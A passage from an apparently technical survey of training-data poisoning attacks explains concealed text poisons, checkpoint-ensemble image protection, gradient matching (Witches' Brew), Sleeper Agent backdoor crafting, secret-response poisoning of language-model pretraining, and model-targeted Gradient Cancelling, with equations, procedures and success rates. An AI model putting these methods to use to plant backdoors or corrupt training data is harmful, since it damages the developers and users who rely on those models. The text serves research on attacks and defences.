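This estimate is reliable only for small movements, and the embeddings of two words can be far apart. Wallace and colleagues therefore used it to shortlist the 50 best tokens for a position. They put each one into the poison, simulated the training step again, measured the adversarial loss and kept the token with the lowest loss. They began with sentences that contained the trigger phrase and replaced tokens until none from the phrase remained. One resulting poison, labelled as a positive review, reads "the problem is that j youth delicious; a stagger to extent lacks focus".

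They tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Concealed poisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | 50, among about 67,000 examples | 49% of negative sentences with the James Bond title classified as positive |
| Continuing a text | 150, among about 50,000 comments | Nearly 20% of continuations of "Apple iPhone" negative |
| Translating German to English | Up to 150, among about 160,000 sentence pairs | "Iced coffee" translated as "hot coffee" over 40% of the time |

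The film-review attack lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Concealing the film's title made the attack less effective, since 50 poisons that openly contained the title succeeded every time. Translation was also harder to attack than it appears from the table, because Wallace and colleagues had to allow the word "coffee" in the poisons and repeated some poisons to reach the larger numbers.

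Every victim was newly trained with a different random seed, so the poisons worked on weights the attacker had never seen. But the victims had the same architecture as the surrogates, and the film-review models all began as the same public language model, RoBERTa, so they probably varied much less than image classifiers trained from scratch. Because Wallace and colleagues did not try crafting poisons on a single surrogate, it is unclear how much the averaging contributed.

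In 2025, Bouaziz and colleagues extended this kind of concealment to pretraining. They made language models learn secret responses to secret prompts when neither appeared in the training data.

### Many checkpoints from one run

Training two dozen surrogates takes a lot of compute, but a single training run produces many different sets of weights. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used checkpoints from one run in place of separate models.

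Like Liu and colleagues, they presented their work as data protection. A company wants to publish a set of images without letting competitors train a good classifier on it, so it makes small changes to every image. This is an indiscriminate attack with a fully poisoned training set. The company has much more control over the data than an ordinary poisoner, who might supply 1% of it.

#### How the images are altered

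Chen and colleagues looked for altered images that a normally trained network would misclassify at every stage of its training. They reasoned that a network that learns from such images will fail to recognize ordinary ones. They did not simulate any training steps.

For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, they picked a wrong class $g(y)$. On CIFAR-10 this was the class five places further along in the list of ten. They then altered the image repeatedly until the checkpoints saw it as a member of the wrong class:

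$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_k(x_t),\, g(y)\big)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the network at checkpoint $k$, and $L$ is its loss on the image when the label is $g(y)$. Adding up the $n$ gradients gives the direction that raises this loss most across all the checkpoints, and the update moves the image the opposite way. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel value should go up or down, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, a value on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by at most 2, which a person can't see.

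The published image keeps its correct label. A network that trains on it learns to associate $y$ with faint patterns from class $g(y)$, and then tends to label real images of class $g(y)$ as $y$.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a common image network, for 120 epochs and saved a checkpoint every 8 epochs, for a total of 15. They also refined the rule above in two ways. The first, feature alignment, replaces the loss $L$ with the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and its average representation of the wrong class. The second, variance reduction, makes 15 trial updates before each real one. Each trial uses a randomly chosen checkpoint and corrects for the difference between that checkpoint's gradient and the average.

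A ResNet18 trained on the original CIFAR-10 images reached 94.56% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues changed the training images by at most 2/255, accuracy fell to 14.68%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The best earlier method, which used a single trained network, reduced accuracy only to 41.35% with about the same computation. When Chen and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 4.73%. Accuracy can fall below chance because the network has learned to mislabel images systematically.

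#### Why one run has enough variety

Chen and colleagues found that checkpoints from the same run have nearly orthogonal gradients (at right angles to each other), even though they share an architecture and a starting point. This suggests that the checkpoints differ enough for averaging over them to help. The comparison used the *cosine* of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average absolute cosine between checkpoints from epochs 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 was close to zero, much as it was between five networks with different architectures. They found the same near-orthogonality on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

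Averaging has a simple effect on orthogonal gradients. Take $n$ gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, and let $\bar{g}$ be their average. The dot product of $\bar{g}$ with any one of them is $1/n$, and the length of $\bar{g}$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine is therefore

$$\cos(\bar{g}, g_j) = \frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the gradients of 15 checkpoints are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine of 0.26 with each of them. An attacker who follows the average makes about a quarter as much progress per step on a given checkpoint as one who follows that checkpoint's gradient alone, but makes the same progress on all fifteen. Following the single gradient makes no progress on the other fourteen, because its cosine with theirs is 0. For comparison, two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10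 images typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

This explains how one altered image can fool all the checkpoints in the average, but not why it works on a new network. If the new network's gradient were orthogonal to the gradients of all fifteen checkpoints, it would also be orthogonal to their average, and following that average would make no progress on the new network. The gradients must therefore have something in common, even if it is too small to notice when comparing two checkpoints.

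To see how averaging could bring out a small common part, suppose that any two gradients have a cosine of 0.05, including the gradient of a network the attacker has never seen. The cosine between the average and the new network's gradient is then

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\big(1 + 0.05\,(n-1)\big)/n}}$$

| Checkpoints averaged | Cosine with a checkpoint in the average | Cosine with a new network |
|---|---|---|
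| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 120 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Averaging gradients from several checkpoints keeps the part they share and partly cancels the parts that differ. Going from 1 checkpoint to 15 triples the cosine similarity between the average gradient and the new network's gradient. Going from 30 to 120 adds little, and the similarity cannot exceed 0.22 however many checkpoints are used.

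The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration. Chen and colleagues reported absolute cosines, which don't show whether two gradients point in similar or opposite directions, so we can't tell from their measurements how much the checkpoints have in common. But the pattern matches their results from averaging 3, 5, 10, 30 and 120 checkpoints. The attack became stronger up to about 30, and using all 120 did not reliably improve it.

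#### Checkpoints against separate models

Chen and colleagues also compared their checkpoints with a conventional ensemble of 30 fully trained networks, with six random seeds for each of five architectures. They limited all changes to 2/255. The last column below shows the accuracy left in victim models, averaged over the same five architectures.

| Source of the gradients | Epochs of surrogate training | Accuracy left, ResNet18 | Accuracy left, average |
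|---|---|---|---|
| One network (best earlier method) | 40 | 41.35% | 45.1% |
| 30 checkpoints from one run | 120 | 19.92% | 21.3% |
| 30 separately trained networks | 3,600 | 16.32% | 19.9% |
| 30 checkpoints with feature alignment | 120 | 16.91% | 19.8% |
| 15 checkpoints with both refinements | 120 | 14.68% | 17.5% |

The plain checkpoints took one-thirtieth of the training and did almost as well as the separate networks. The refined version did better than both, but Chen and colleagues did not apply the refinements to the separate networks, so this doesn't show that checkpoints are better.

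These results also bear on the question Huang and colleagues left open. Checkpoints from a single run share one random start and differ only in their stage of training, yet they worked nearly as well as networks with different starts and architectures. The same may not hold for an attack on one chosen image with a small number of poisons, which have to outweigh a large amount of clean data.

#### Where the protection fails

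Protection of this kind seems to depend on altering nearly every image. He et al. tested the earlier single-network method with changes of up to 8/255. A ResNet18 reached only 11.9% accuracy when they altered all the CIFAR-10 training images, but 88.2% when they left a fifth of them clean. They did not test the version with checkpoints, but it relies on the same kind of alteration.

Victims can also recover most of the lost accuracy through *adversarial training*, in which they repeatedly alter the training images to fool the current network and train it on the altered images. This raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' ResNet18 from 4.73% to 82.51%, close to the roughly 85% that He and colleagues report for adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images.

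Chen and colleagues argue that their method is still useful because adversarial training takes several times as much computation and somewhat reduces the victim's accuracy. They also found that the same adversarial training restored accuracy to only 13.19% when they combined their usual changes with a change of any size to a single pixel. A variant of adversarial training that measures the size of the alterations differently still restored it to 71.01%.

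### Preparing for the worst nearby model

An average can hide failures, since poisons that work very well on most surrogates may do nothing on the rest. He and colleagues proposed crafting for an unfavourable model instead. They take one trained surrogate, shift its weights a short distance in the direction that most weakens the attack, and craft the poisons against the shifted weights:

$$\min_{P} \; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P) + v\big)$$

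The method limits the length of the shift $v$ to $\rho = 0.05$. It approximates the worst shift by moving the weights along the gradient of the adversarial loss, which takes little extra computation. Choosing poisons that still work after this shift is meant to find ones that will also work on the different weights produced by retraining. However, the shifted model only approximates a retrained model, whose weights may be much further from the original ones.

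He and colleagues added this step to *gradient matching*, an attack that alters poisons until their training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal. With 1% of CIFAR-10's training images poisoned and changes of up to 8/255, the step raised the attack's success rate from 35.4% to 48.4%. They also tried averaging over several architectures and random starts instead. This gave a lower success rate with a few models and a comparable one with more, but using more models took far longer.

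The same experiments included the attack by Huang and colleagues, which uses staggered surrogates and succeeded 28.1% of the time under those conditions. Gradient matching succeeded 35.4% of the time, even without the extra step. The gap grew when He and colleagues allowed larger changes of up to 16/255, with gradient matching succeeding 72.9% of the time and Huang and colleagues' attack 42.5%.

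## Matching gradients at one checkpoint and retraining the surrogate

Gradient matching needs only one checkpoint and simulates no training steps. It succeeded more often than staggered surrogates in He and colleagues' tests. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) developed it for targeted clean-label attacks. In one experiment, they tried to make a network classify a particular photo of an otter as a Labrador retriever.

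The easiest way to do that would be to add the otter photo to the training data with the label "Labrador", so that every training step on it would directly lower the adversarial loss. A clean-label attacker can't use such an obviously mislabelled image. But a training example affects the weights only through its gradient, so the attacker can slightly alter real photos of Labradors until their combined gradient resembles that of the mislabelled otter photo.

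### The matching loss

The attacker starts with a surrogate that has already trained on clean data and keeps its weights $\theta$ fixed. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the adversarial loss at $\theta$, and let $g_P$ be the sum of the poisons' training gradients. Geiping and colleagues alter the poisons to minimize

$$B(P) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_P}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\| \, \|g_P\|}$$

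The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

This loss ignores the gradients' lengths, which change so much during training that no poison could match them at every stage. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match length as well as direction, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. Matching both worked better only in unusually narrow networks.

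Crafting starts with images from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target, each with a small random alteration. At each step, the attacker computes $B$, changes the pixels to lower it, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The attacker makes eight attempts of 250 steps, each from new random alterations, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $B$.

The restarts take little compute because each step uses only the poisons and one set of weights. The attacker doesn't need to process the rest of the training data or even know exactly what it contains.

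### Why matched gradients lower the adversarial loss

Suppose the victim's weights are $\theta$ and its next training step follows the gradient $g$. If the step is small, the adversarial loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta \, g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g$$

If the training loss is a sum over examples, $g$ is the sum of $g_D$ from the clean examples and $g_P$ from the poisons. The dot product of two gradients equals their lengths multiplied together and then by their cosine, and the cosine of $g_{\text{adv}}$ and $g_P$ is $1 - B$. This gives

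$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta \, g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_D - \eta \, \|g_{\text{adv}}\| \, \|g_P\| \, (1 - B)$$

The last term is the poisons' contribution. The lower $B$ is, the more the poisons reduce the adversarial loss.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{adv}} = (3, 4)$ and a clean-data gradient of $(1, -1)$. The two gradients have a dot product of $-1$, so a step on the clean data with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the adversarial loss by about 0.1. The attacker then adds one image whose gradient is $(0.8, -0.6)$. This gradient is at right angles to $g_{\text{adv}}$, so $B$ is 1 and the image has no effect on the adversarial loss. If the attacker alters the image until its gradient is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the dot product with $g_{\text{adv}}$ becomes 4.8 and $B$ falls to 0.04. A step on the clean data and the poison together now lowers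 the adversarial loss by about 0.38.

The approximation breaks down if the step is too large. Let $H$ be a limit on how quickly the adversarial gradient can change as the weights move. Geiping and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss is certain to fall if

$$\eta H < \frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g\|} \cos(g_{\text{adv}}, g)$$

They also prove that if steps stay this small and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive value, training approaches a point where the adversarial gradient is zero. This point is usually a local minimum of the adversarial loss, though the loss there may not be low enough for the network to misclassify the target. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, while real victims use small batches and usually momentum.

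The cosine in the proof uses the gradient over all the training data, both clean and poisoned. Crafting the poisons changes only their contribution to that gradient, so even perfectly matched poisons can fail if the clean data contribute a large enough gradient in the opposite direction.

### How long the alignment lasts

The argument so far covers a single training step from the weights the attacker used to craft the poisons. Beyond that step, the attacker has to assume that poisons matched at one checkpoint stay at least roughly matched at all the weights the victim's model reaches during training. Geiping and colleagues call this the strongest assumption in their proof.

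One argument that the alignment lasts as the weights change uses a limiting case. If the alterations were unlimited, the best poison would be the target image itself, and its gradient would match at every setting of the weights. Larger alterations should therefore make the alignment last longer, but this doesn't show how well it lasts when the alterations are too small to see.

As evidence, they trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data. In each epoch, they measured the average cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradients of the training batches. The cosine was positive for both networks early in training. It stayed positive to the end for the poisoned network but became negative for the clean one, which means that ordinary training was pushing the target away from the attacker's label.

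The cosines were averages over batches of 128 images, which contain only one or two poisons each if 1% of the data is poisoned. Geiping and colleagues therefore consider their sign more important than their size. The experiment shows that the poisons outweighed the clean data throughout that run. But because it measured whole batches, it doesn't show how closely the poisons' own gradient continued to match.

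A checkpoint from a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be enough when the limit on visible changes was loose, but under a stricter limit the attack worked better the longer the surrogate had trained.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Victims usually crop, shift and flip their training images at random, which can undo the gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues tested this with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel values changed by up to 16 out of 255. The attack always succeeded when victims trained without these random changes, but succeeded 32.5% of the time when they trained with them. Applying similar random changes while crafting the poison raised the success rate to 91%.

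Crafting on eight surrogates without random crops and flips reached 79%. The comparison suggests that these victim models were also trained on randomly altered images, although the published table lists them as trained without such changes. Averaging over surrogates clearly helped, but one surrogate with random crops and flips did at least as well with much less computation.

On ResNet-18 with the same limits, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for Huang and colleagues' attack. The gap was smaller in later tests by He and colleagues.

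Gradient matching did better, which is odd because it is close to a one-step simulation, and Huang and colleagues had found one step clearly weaker than two. One possible explanation is that its crafting steps take little compute, which allows more thorough crafting. When Geiping and colleagues cut crafting from 250 steps to 50, their success rate fell to 40%, about the same as the older attack's. The two methods' steps aren't equivalent, though, so this is only weak evidence.

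They also ran a standard benchmark with a stricter limit of 8 out of 255, again poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the attack succeeded over 100 trials against three network architectures.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

None of the four earlier attacks in the benchmark exceeded 4% on any architecture. Extra surrogates of the same kind helped only against ResNet-18, and with 100 trials, part of that ten-point gain could be chance. Adding VGG11 to the ensemble helped much more clearly, but only against VGG11 victims.

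Gradient matching was also the first attack of this kind to work on the full ImageNet dataset, which has over a million images. Geiping and colleagues used public pretrained networks as surrogates, so they didn't have to train an ImageNet model to make the poisons, which took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They poisoned one image in 2,000, changing pixel values by at most 8. They tested ten targets, training one new ResNet-18 victim for each, and eight of the ten victims misclassified their target.

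The attack also succeeded in all five runs when the victims randomly discarded half of the ImageNet training set, including half of the poisons. It succeeded in three of five runs when they discarded 70%.

The attack was less successful in a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained models on uploaded data without revealing their architecture. Geiping and colleagues allowed larger changes of up to 32 and trained five models. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions every time but came first only once.

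Researchers still use gradient matching to test defences. *SAGE* (2026), for example, tests its method for cleaning poisoned training data against gradient matching and other attacks.

### Retraining the surrogate

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 90% of the time with one target but only 36% of the time for each target when there were four, because the same poisons had to match four different gradients. A backdoor is even harder to achieve, since it should work on any image that contains the trigger.

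*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to backdoors, using a small colourful patch as the trigger. For example, an attacker might want a network to recognize dogs normally but classify any dog with the patch as a cat. The poisons are slightly altered, correctly labelled photos of cats without the patch. The adversarial loss is the network's average loss on photos of dogs with the patch added and the label "cat". The attacker uses these dog photos only to compute the gradient, not as training data.

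Souri and colleagues worried that the poisons would overfit to a surrogate trained only on clean data, since the real victim trains on the poisons. They therefore retrain the surrogate during crafting. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, crafting takes 250 steps:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data and craft the poisons against it for 50 steps.
2. Train the surrogate for 40 epochs on the full dataset, including the current poisons.
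3. Craft for another 50 steps, starting from the current poisons but using the surrogate's new weights.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the surrogate has retrained four times.

A surrogate that has trained on the first version of the poisons has already learned part of the backdoor. Its adversarial gradient should point towards what it hasn't learned yet, which the attacker can try to teach it by adjusting the poisons over the next 50 steps. Huang and colleagues' surrogates, by contrast, trained only on clean data between rounds of crafting.

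Souri and colleagues also choose which images to poison, picking those with the largest training gradients at the surrogate's weights because these can have the most influence on training.

#### What each change contributed

Souri and colleagues tested these changes separately and together on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the images by changing their pixel values by up to 16. The success rate is the share of patched images that a newly trained ResNet-18 assigned to the attacker's class.

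| Crafting method | Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | 1 | 34% |
| With retraining | 1 | 59% |
| With image selection | 1 | 63% |
| With image selection | 4 | 75% |
| With retraining and image selection | 1 | 85% |
| With retraining and image selection | 4 | 88% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Retraining added 25 points on its own and 22 when combined with image selection. Selection added 30 points on its own and 26 when combined with retraining. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, and each change helped about as much with the other as without it.

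The benefit of using four surrogates is less certain. It was 11 points without retraining and only 3 with it, which is well within the margin of error. An attacker who retrains one surrogate apparently gains little from adding others, at least when the victim has the same architecture.

Retraining more times also increased the success rate. With image selection in use throughout, two retrainings raised it from 63% to 71%, four to 85%, and eight to 86%. On ImageNet, where Souri and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the images, two retrainings raised it from 22% to 44%.

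It isn't clear why retraining helps so much. It may let the attacker account for how networks respond to the poisons, as Souri and colleagues intended. But each retraining also produces a new set of weights, so the poisons have to work on five checkpoints instead of one, much as in an ensemble. Using four separate surrogates helped only half as much as retraining four times, which suggests that training on the poisons matters. Retraining the surrogate on clean data would have been a better test, but Souri and colleagues did not try it. They also don't specify whether each retraining continues from the old weights or starts afresh.

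To check whether the improved poisons stayed aligned for longer, they measured the cosine between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient throughout the victim's training. This is a more direct test than Geiping and colleagues' measurement of whole batches. Poisons made with both retraining and selection stayed much better aligned than those made with neither. Because the experiment added both changes at once, it doesn't show which was responsible.

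Even the full method was inconsistent. It succeeded on more than 95% of patched images in most trials, but did badly enough on some pairs of classes to bring the average down to 85%.

*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (2025) used a similar matching loss to plant backdoors in mobile-phone agents, models that process images and carry out a user's instructions. The attacker can still make small changes to the pixels of the poisons' images, and leaves their text clean.

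### Teaching a language model a secret

Bouaziz and colleagues extended gradient matching to language-model pretraining as a way for dataset owners to trace the use of their text.

The owner wants a suspect model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Bouaziz and colleagues craft poisons that teach the response without containing the full secret, because if both were in her dataset, the model's developer could block any output that repeats the training text word for word. The adversarial loss is the model's loss on the secret response given the secret prompt, and the poisons' ordinary training gradient has to match the gradient of that loss.

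#### Making text adjustable

Because a token can't change slightly, each position in a poison holds a mixture of tokens during crafting. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the attacker stores an adjustable score $\Psi_{i,v}$ that represents how suitable it is for position $i$. A formula known as the Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\Psi_{i,v} + G_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\Psi_{i,u} + G_{i,u})/\tau\big)}$$

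$G_{i,v}$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The model receives a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, with $\pi_{i,v}$ as the weights. For example, a position might hold 90% "river" and 10% "lake". The scores are continuous, so the attacker can differentiate the matching loss with respect to them and improve every position at once.

The noise changes which token dominates from one evaluation to the next, so the scores have to work for many of the texts they could produce. A low temperature keeps each mixture close to a single token. After 200 steps, Bouaziz and colleagues draw one token for each position and decode them into text. The finished text's gradient only approximates the one they optimized, because the model trains on single tokens rather than mixtures.

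Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, replaced one token at a time.

#### What the models learned

The secret prompts were 256 random tokens, and the responses were 1, 5 or 10 random tokens. For each secret, Bouaziz and colleagues crafted 64 poisons of 256 tokens and scattered copies through the training data. These copies made up 0.003% of the tokens in the main experiments, and as little as 0.001% could be enough.

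The test for the secret checks whether the correct token is among the model's 20 most probable tokens at each position of the response. The table shows how often this was the case for five-token responses.

| Parameters | Surrogate's training tokens | Victim's training tokens | Correct token in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 100 billion | 5 billion | 20% |
| 360 million | 20 billion | 5 billion | 80% |
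| 1.4 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion | 100% |

These rates didn't change after the victim models trained on another billion tokens of clean text. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

Each surrogate had trained for longer than its victim ever did, so the poisons worked at earlier stages of training than the checkpoint used to craft them. This is some evidence that the alignment also lasts in language models. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the poisons, but the difference in training length may partly explain the smallest model's poor result. Its surrogate had trained on 20 times as many tokens as the victim, compared with 4 times and twice as many for the other two.

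Even partial learning can help the dataset's owner show that a model trained on her data. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that never saw the poisons has a 0.04% chance of ranking any particular response token in its top 20, and about a 0.2% chance of at least one hit in a five-token response. With four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of a clean model matching the largest model's result was about $10^{-55}$. The owner can therefore be very confident that the model trained on her data, but the model might still not reliably write out the whole response unprompted.

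#### How hidden the secret is

The full secret never appears in the training data, but parts of it can. In an example from Bouaziz and colleagues, the response seems to be "PA fulfil evolvedHop Walter". The poisons include both "PA fulfil evolved" and "evolvedHop Walter", which together contain the whole response. The optimizer may have arrived at a simple method of teaching a phrase in overlapping pieces. Still, the crafted poisons did much better than one handmade alternative, which paired single tokens from the prompt and response in otherwise random text. On the 360-million-parameter model with one-token responses, a clean model's chance of matching the result was about $10^{-14}$ for the crafted poisons and at best $10^{-4}$ for the handmade ones.

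The poisons are also gibberish, and a standard text-quality filter flagged all of them. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise them and relied on the size of the dataset to hide them.

#### Share or number of poisons

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Bouaziz and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned tokens or only on their number. They doubled the training data of the 360-million-parameter model twice, from 5 to 20 billion tokens, and halved the poisoned share each time to keep the number of poisoned tokens constant. The correct token was in the top 20 for 25% of the response with 5 billion training tokens, 25% with 10 billion and 20% with 20 billion. They suggest that the attack needs a "critical mass" of around 120,000 poisoned tokens, whatever the size of the dataset.

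Souly and colleagues found a similar result for handwritten poisons, but the evidence for crafted ones is weaker because the test used only one secret, and results probably vary a good deal from one secret to another. In the experiment on five-token responses, a model of the same size had reached 80% at the same starting share.

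## Steering training towards chosen weights

Gradient matching pushes the victim's weights in a useful direction but doesn't specify where training will end. A *model-targeted* attacker first picks a set of weights that already produces the desired behavior, then looks for poisons that make the victim's training end at those weights. Finding suitable weights is fairly easy, because attackers can train or edit their own models however they like.

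Choosing the target weights in advance simplifies the bilevel problem, because the attacker can measure losses and gradients at those weights instead of predicting how each poison would change an unknown future model. But there may be no set of poisons that leads to those weights, or the attacker may need far more poisons than the victim would ever include in the training data.

### Adding one poison at a time

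Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, built up the set of poisons gradually:

1. Train an intermediate model on the clean data and the poisons chosen so far.
2. Find the example on which the intermediate model's loss most exceeds the target model's loss.
3. Add that example to the poisons and repeat.

If $\theta_t$ stands for the intermediate weights and $\theta_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target weights, the second step is

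$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{(x,\,y)} \big[\, \ell(\theta_t;\, x, y) - \ell(\theta_{\text{tgt}};\, x, y) \,\big]$$

Suppose the earlier one-weight model is trained on nine numbers that average 0, so its weight is 0. The attacker wants the weight to be 1 and may add numbers between −5 and 5. The clean model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most at 5, so the attacker adds a 5. Retraining gives a weight of 5/10, or 0.5. A second 5 raises it to 0.91, and a third raises it past the target to 1.25. The loss gap is now largest at −5, so the attacker adds a −5, which lowers the weight to 0.77. The weight keeps crossing 1, but the swings shrink because each new number is a smaller share of the data.

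The largest gap in the second step also measures how far the intermediate model is from the target. If the gap is $\varepsilon$, the intermediate model's loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the target's on any example. Suya and colleagues proved that within $T$ steps the procedure produces a model whose gap is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta + \alpha(T)}{\gamma\, T}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does, $\gamma$ is a positive constant, and $\alpha(T)$ grows no faster than $\log T$. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero roughly as $\log T / T$, although the paper's abstract states a slower rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Targets that fit the clean data fairly well are easier to approach.

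The proof requires a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped and so has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The loss must also curve enough, either on its own or with a regularizer, a penalty on large weights. Training on some dataset must also be able to produce the target weights. Linear classifiers such as support vector machines and logistic regression can meet these conditions, but deep networks don't.

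#### A minimum number of poisons

Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of poisons. If there are too few, some other model fits the combined data better than the target does, and training ends there instead. Leaving out the regularizer, the bound for any rival weights $\theta$ is

$$|P| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_{\text{tgt}};\, D) - L(\theta;\, D)}{\max_{(x,\,y)} \big[\, \ell(\theta;\, x, y) - \ell(\theta_{\text{tgt}};\, x, y) \,\big]}$$

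The numerator is the rival's advantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most of that advantage one poison can offset. In the example, rivals just below 1 give a bound of 2.25, so the attacker needs at least three poisons.

The attack came close to this bound in some experiments. On a dataset of 15,682 people labelled as having high or low incomes, the target model misclassified everyone in one group of low earners. With 1,866 poisons, a support vector machine's accuracy on that group fell from 100% to 0.5%. By the bound, producing the same model required at least 1,667. On images of the digits 1 and 7, one attack used 1,737 poisons but the bound was only 874, so a more efficient attack might exist.

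These attackers knew the clean data and the training procedure, and they could give each poison any features and any label. Their method requires training a new model for each poison, which is practical for a linear classifier but takes a lot of computation for a large network.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoided the retraining. Gradient descent stops where the training gradient is zero, so they looked for poisons whose gradient at the target weights is equal and opposite to that of the clean data. If $g_D$ and $g_P$ are the summed gradients of the clean data and the poisons at those weights, the attack, called Gradient Cancelling, is

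$$\min_{P} \; \big\| g_D(\theta_{\text{tgt}}) + g_P(\theta_{\text{tgt}}) \big\|^2$$

In the one-weight model, the nine clean numbers have a total gradient of 18 at the target weight of 1. A poison $p$ has a gradient of $2(1 - p)$, which is −18 when $p$ is 10. The exact formula also gave $p = 10$.

For image classifiers, Lu and colleagues get the target weights by taking a trained model and changing its weights by a limited amount to damage its accuracy, so the attacker works from a checkpoint that no training run has yet reached. They then copy clean images and alter the pixels to bring the combined gradient closer to zero, keeping the labels and target weights fixed.

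For a convex model, the attacker only needs poisoned data that makes the gradient zero at the chosen weights, because training can't end anywhere else. A deep network has many points where the gradient is zero, and training from random weights may never come near the one the attacker prepared.

#### When a target is reachable

Poisons can cancel the clean gradient only if their own gradients are large enough. If the attacker in the one-weight example can't use numbers above 5, each poison contributes at most −8. Cancelling the clean gradient of 18 therefore takes at least 18/8 = 2.25 poisons, which matches Suya and colleagues' bound. Without the cap, one poison is enough. Lu and colleagues similarly showed that in least-squares regression, any share of poison, however small, can produce any target if the poisons can be extreme enough.

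Common classification losses limit how hard a poison can pull, even if its features are unlimited. For logistic regression with two classes, let $m$ be an example's margin, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and grows with its confidence. The dot product of the weights with that example's gradient is $-m/(1 + e^m)$. This never falls below about −0.28, because examples with a large margin already fit so well that they have almost no gradient. Let $\epsilon$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, and $\bar{g}_D$ the average clean gradient at the target weights $w$. The poisons can cancel the clean gradient only if

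$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{ \frac{w \cdot \bar{g}_D}{0.28},\; 0 \right\}$$

For example, if $w \cdot \bar{g}_D$ is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier makes it less confident without changing its predictions, and Lu and colleagues found that this considerably lowered the minimum ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

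For two-class linear models, the condition is also sufficient if the attacker can use any poisons. On a toy dataset of this kind, the attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero only once $\epsilon$ reached $\tau$. With neural networks, crossing the threshold is necessary but may not be enough.

In their larger experiments, Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula even with ten classes, because it predicted the results better. It gives a threshold about four times the one they could prove for ten classes, so it is closer to a rule of thumb than a strict limit. For one ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, the formula gave a threshold of 1.29, or 129 poisons for every 100 clean images. The target weights were 21.7 percentage points less accurate than the clean model. The table shows how much accuracy victims lost when trained from scratch on the poisoned data.

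| Poisons per 100 clean images | Gradient Cancelling | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.7 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 16.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 18.3 points | 9.8 points |
| 129 (the threshold) | 20.0 points | not reported |

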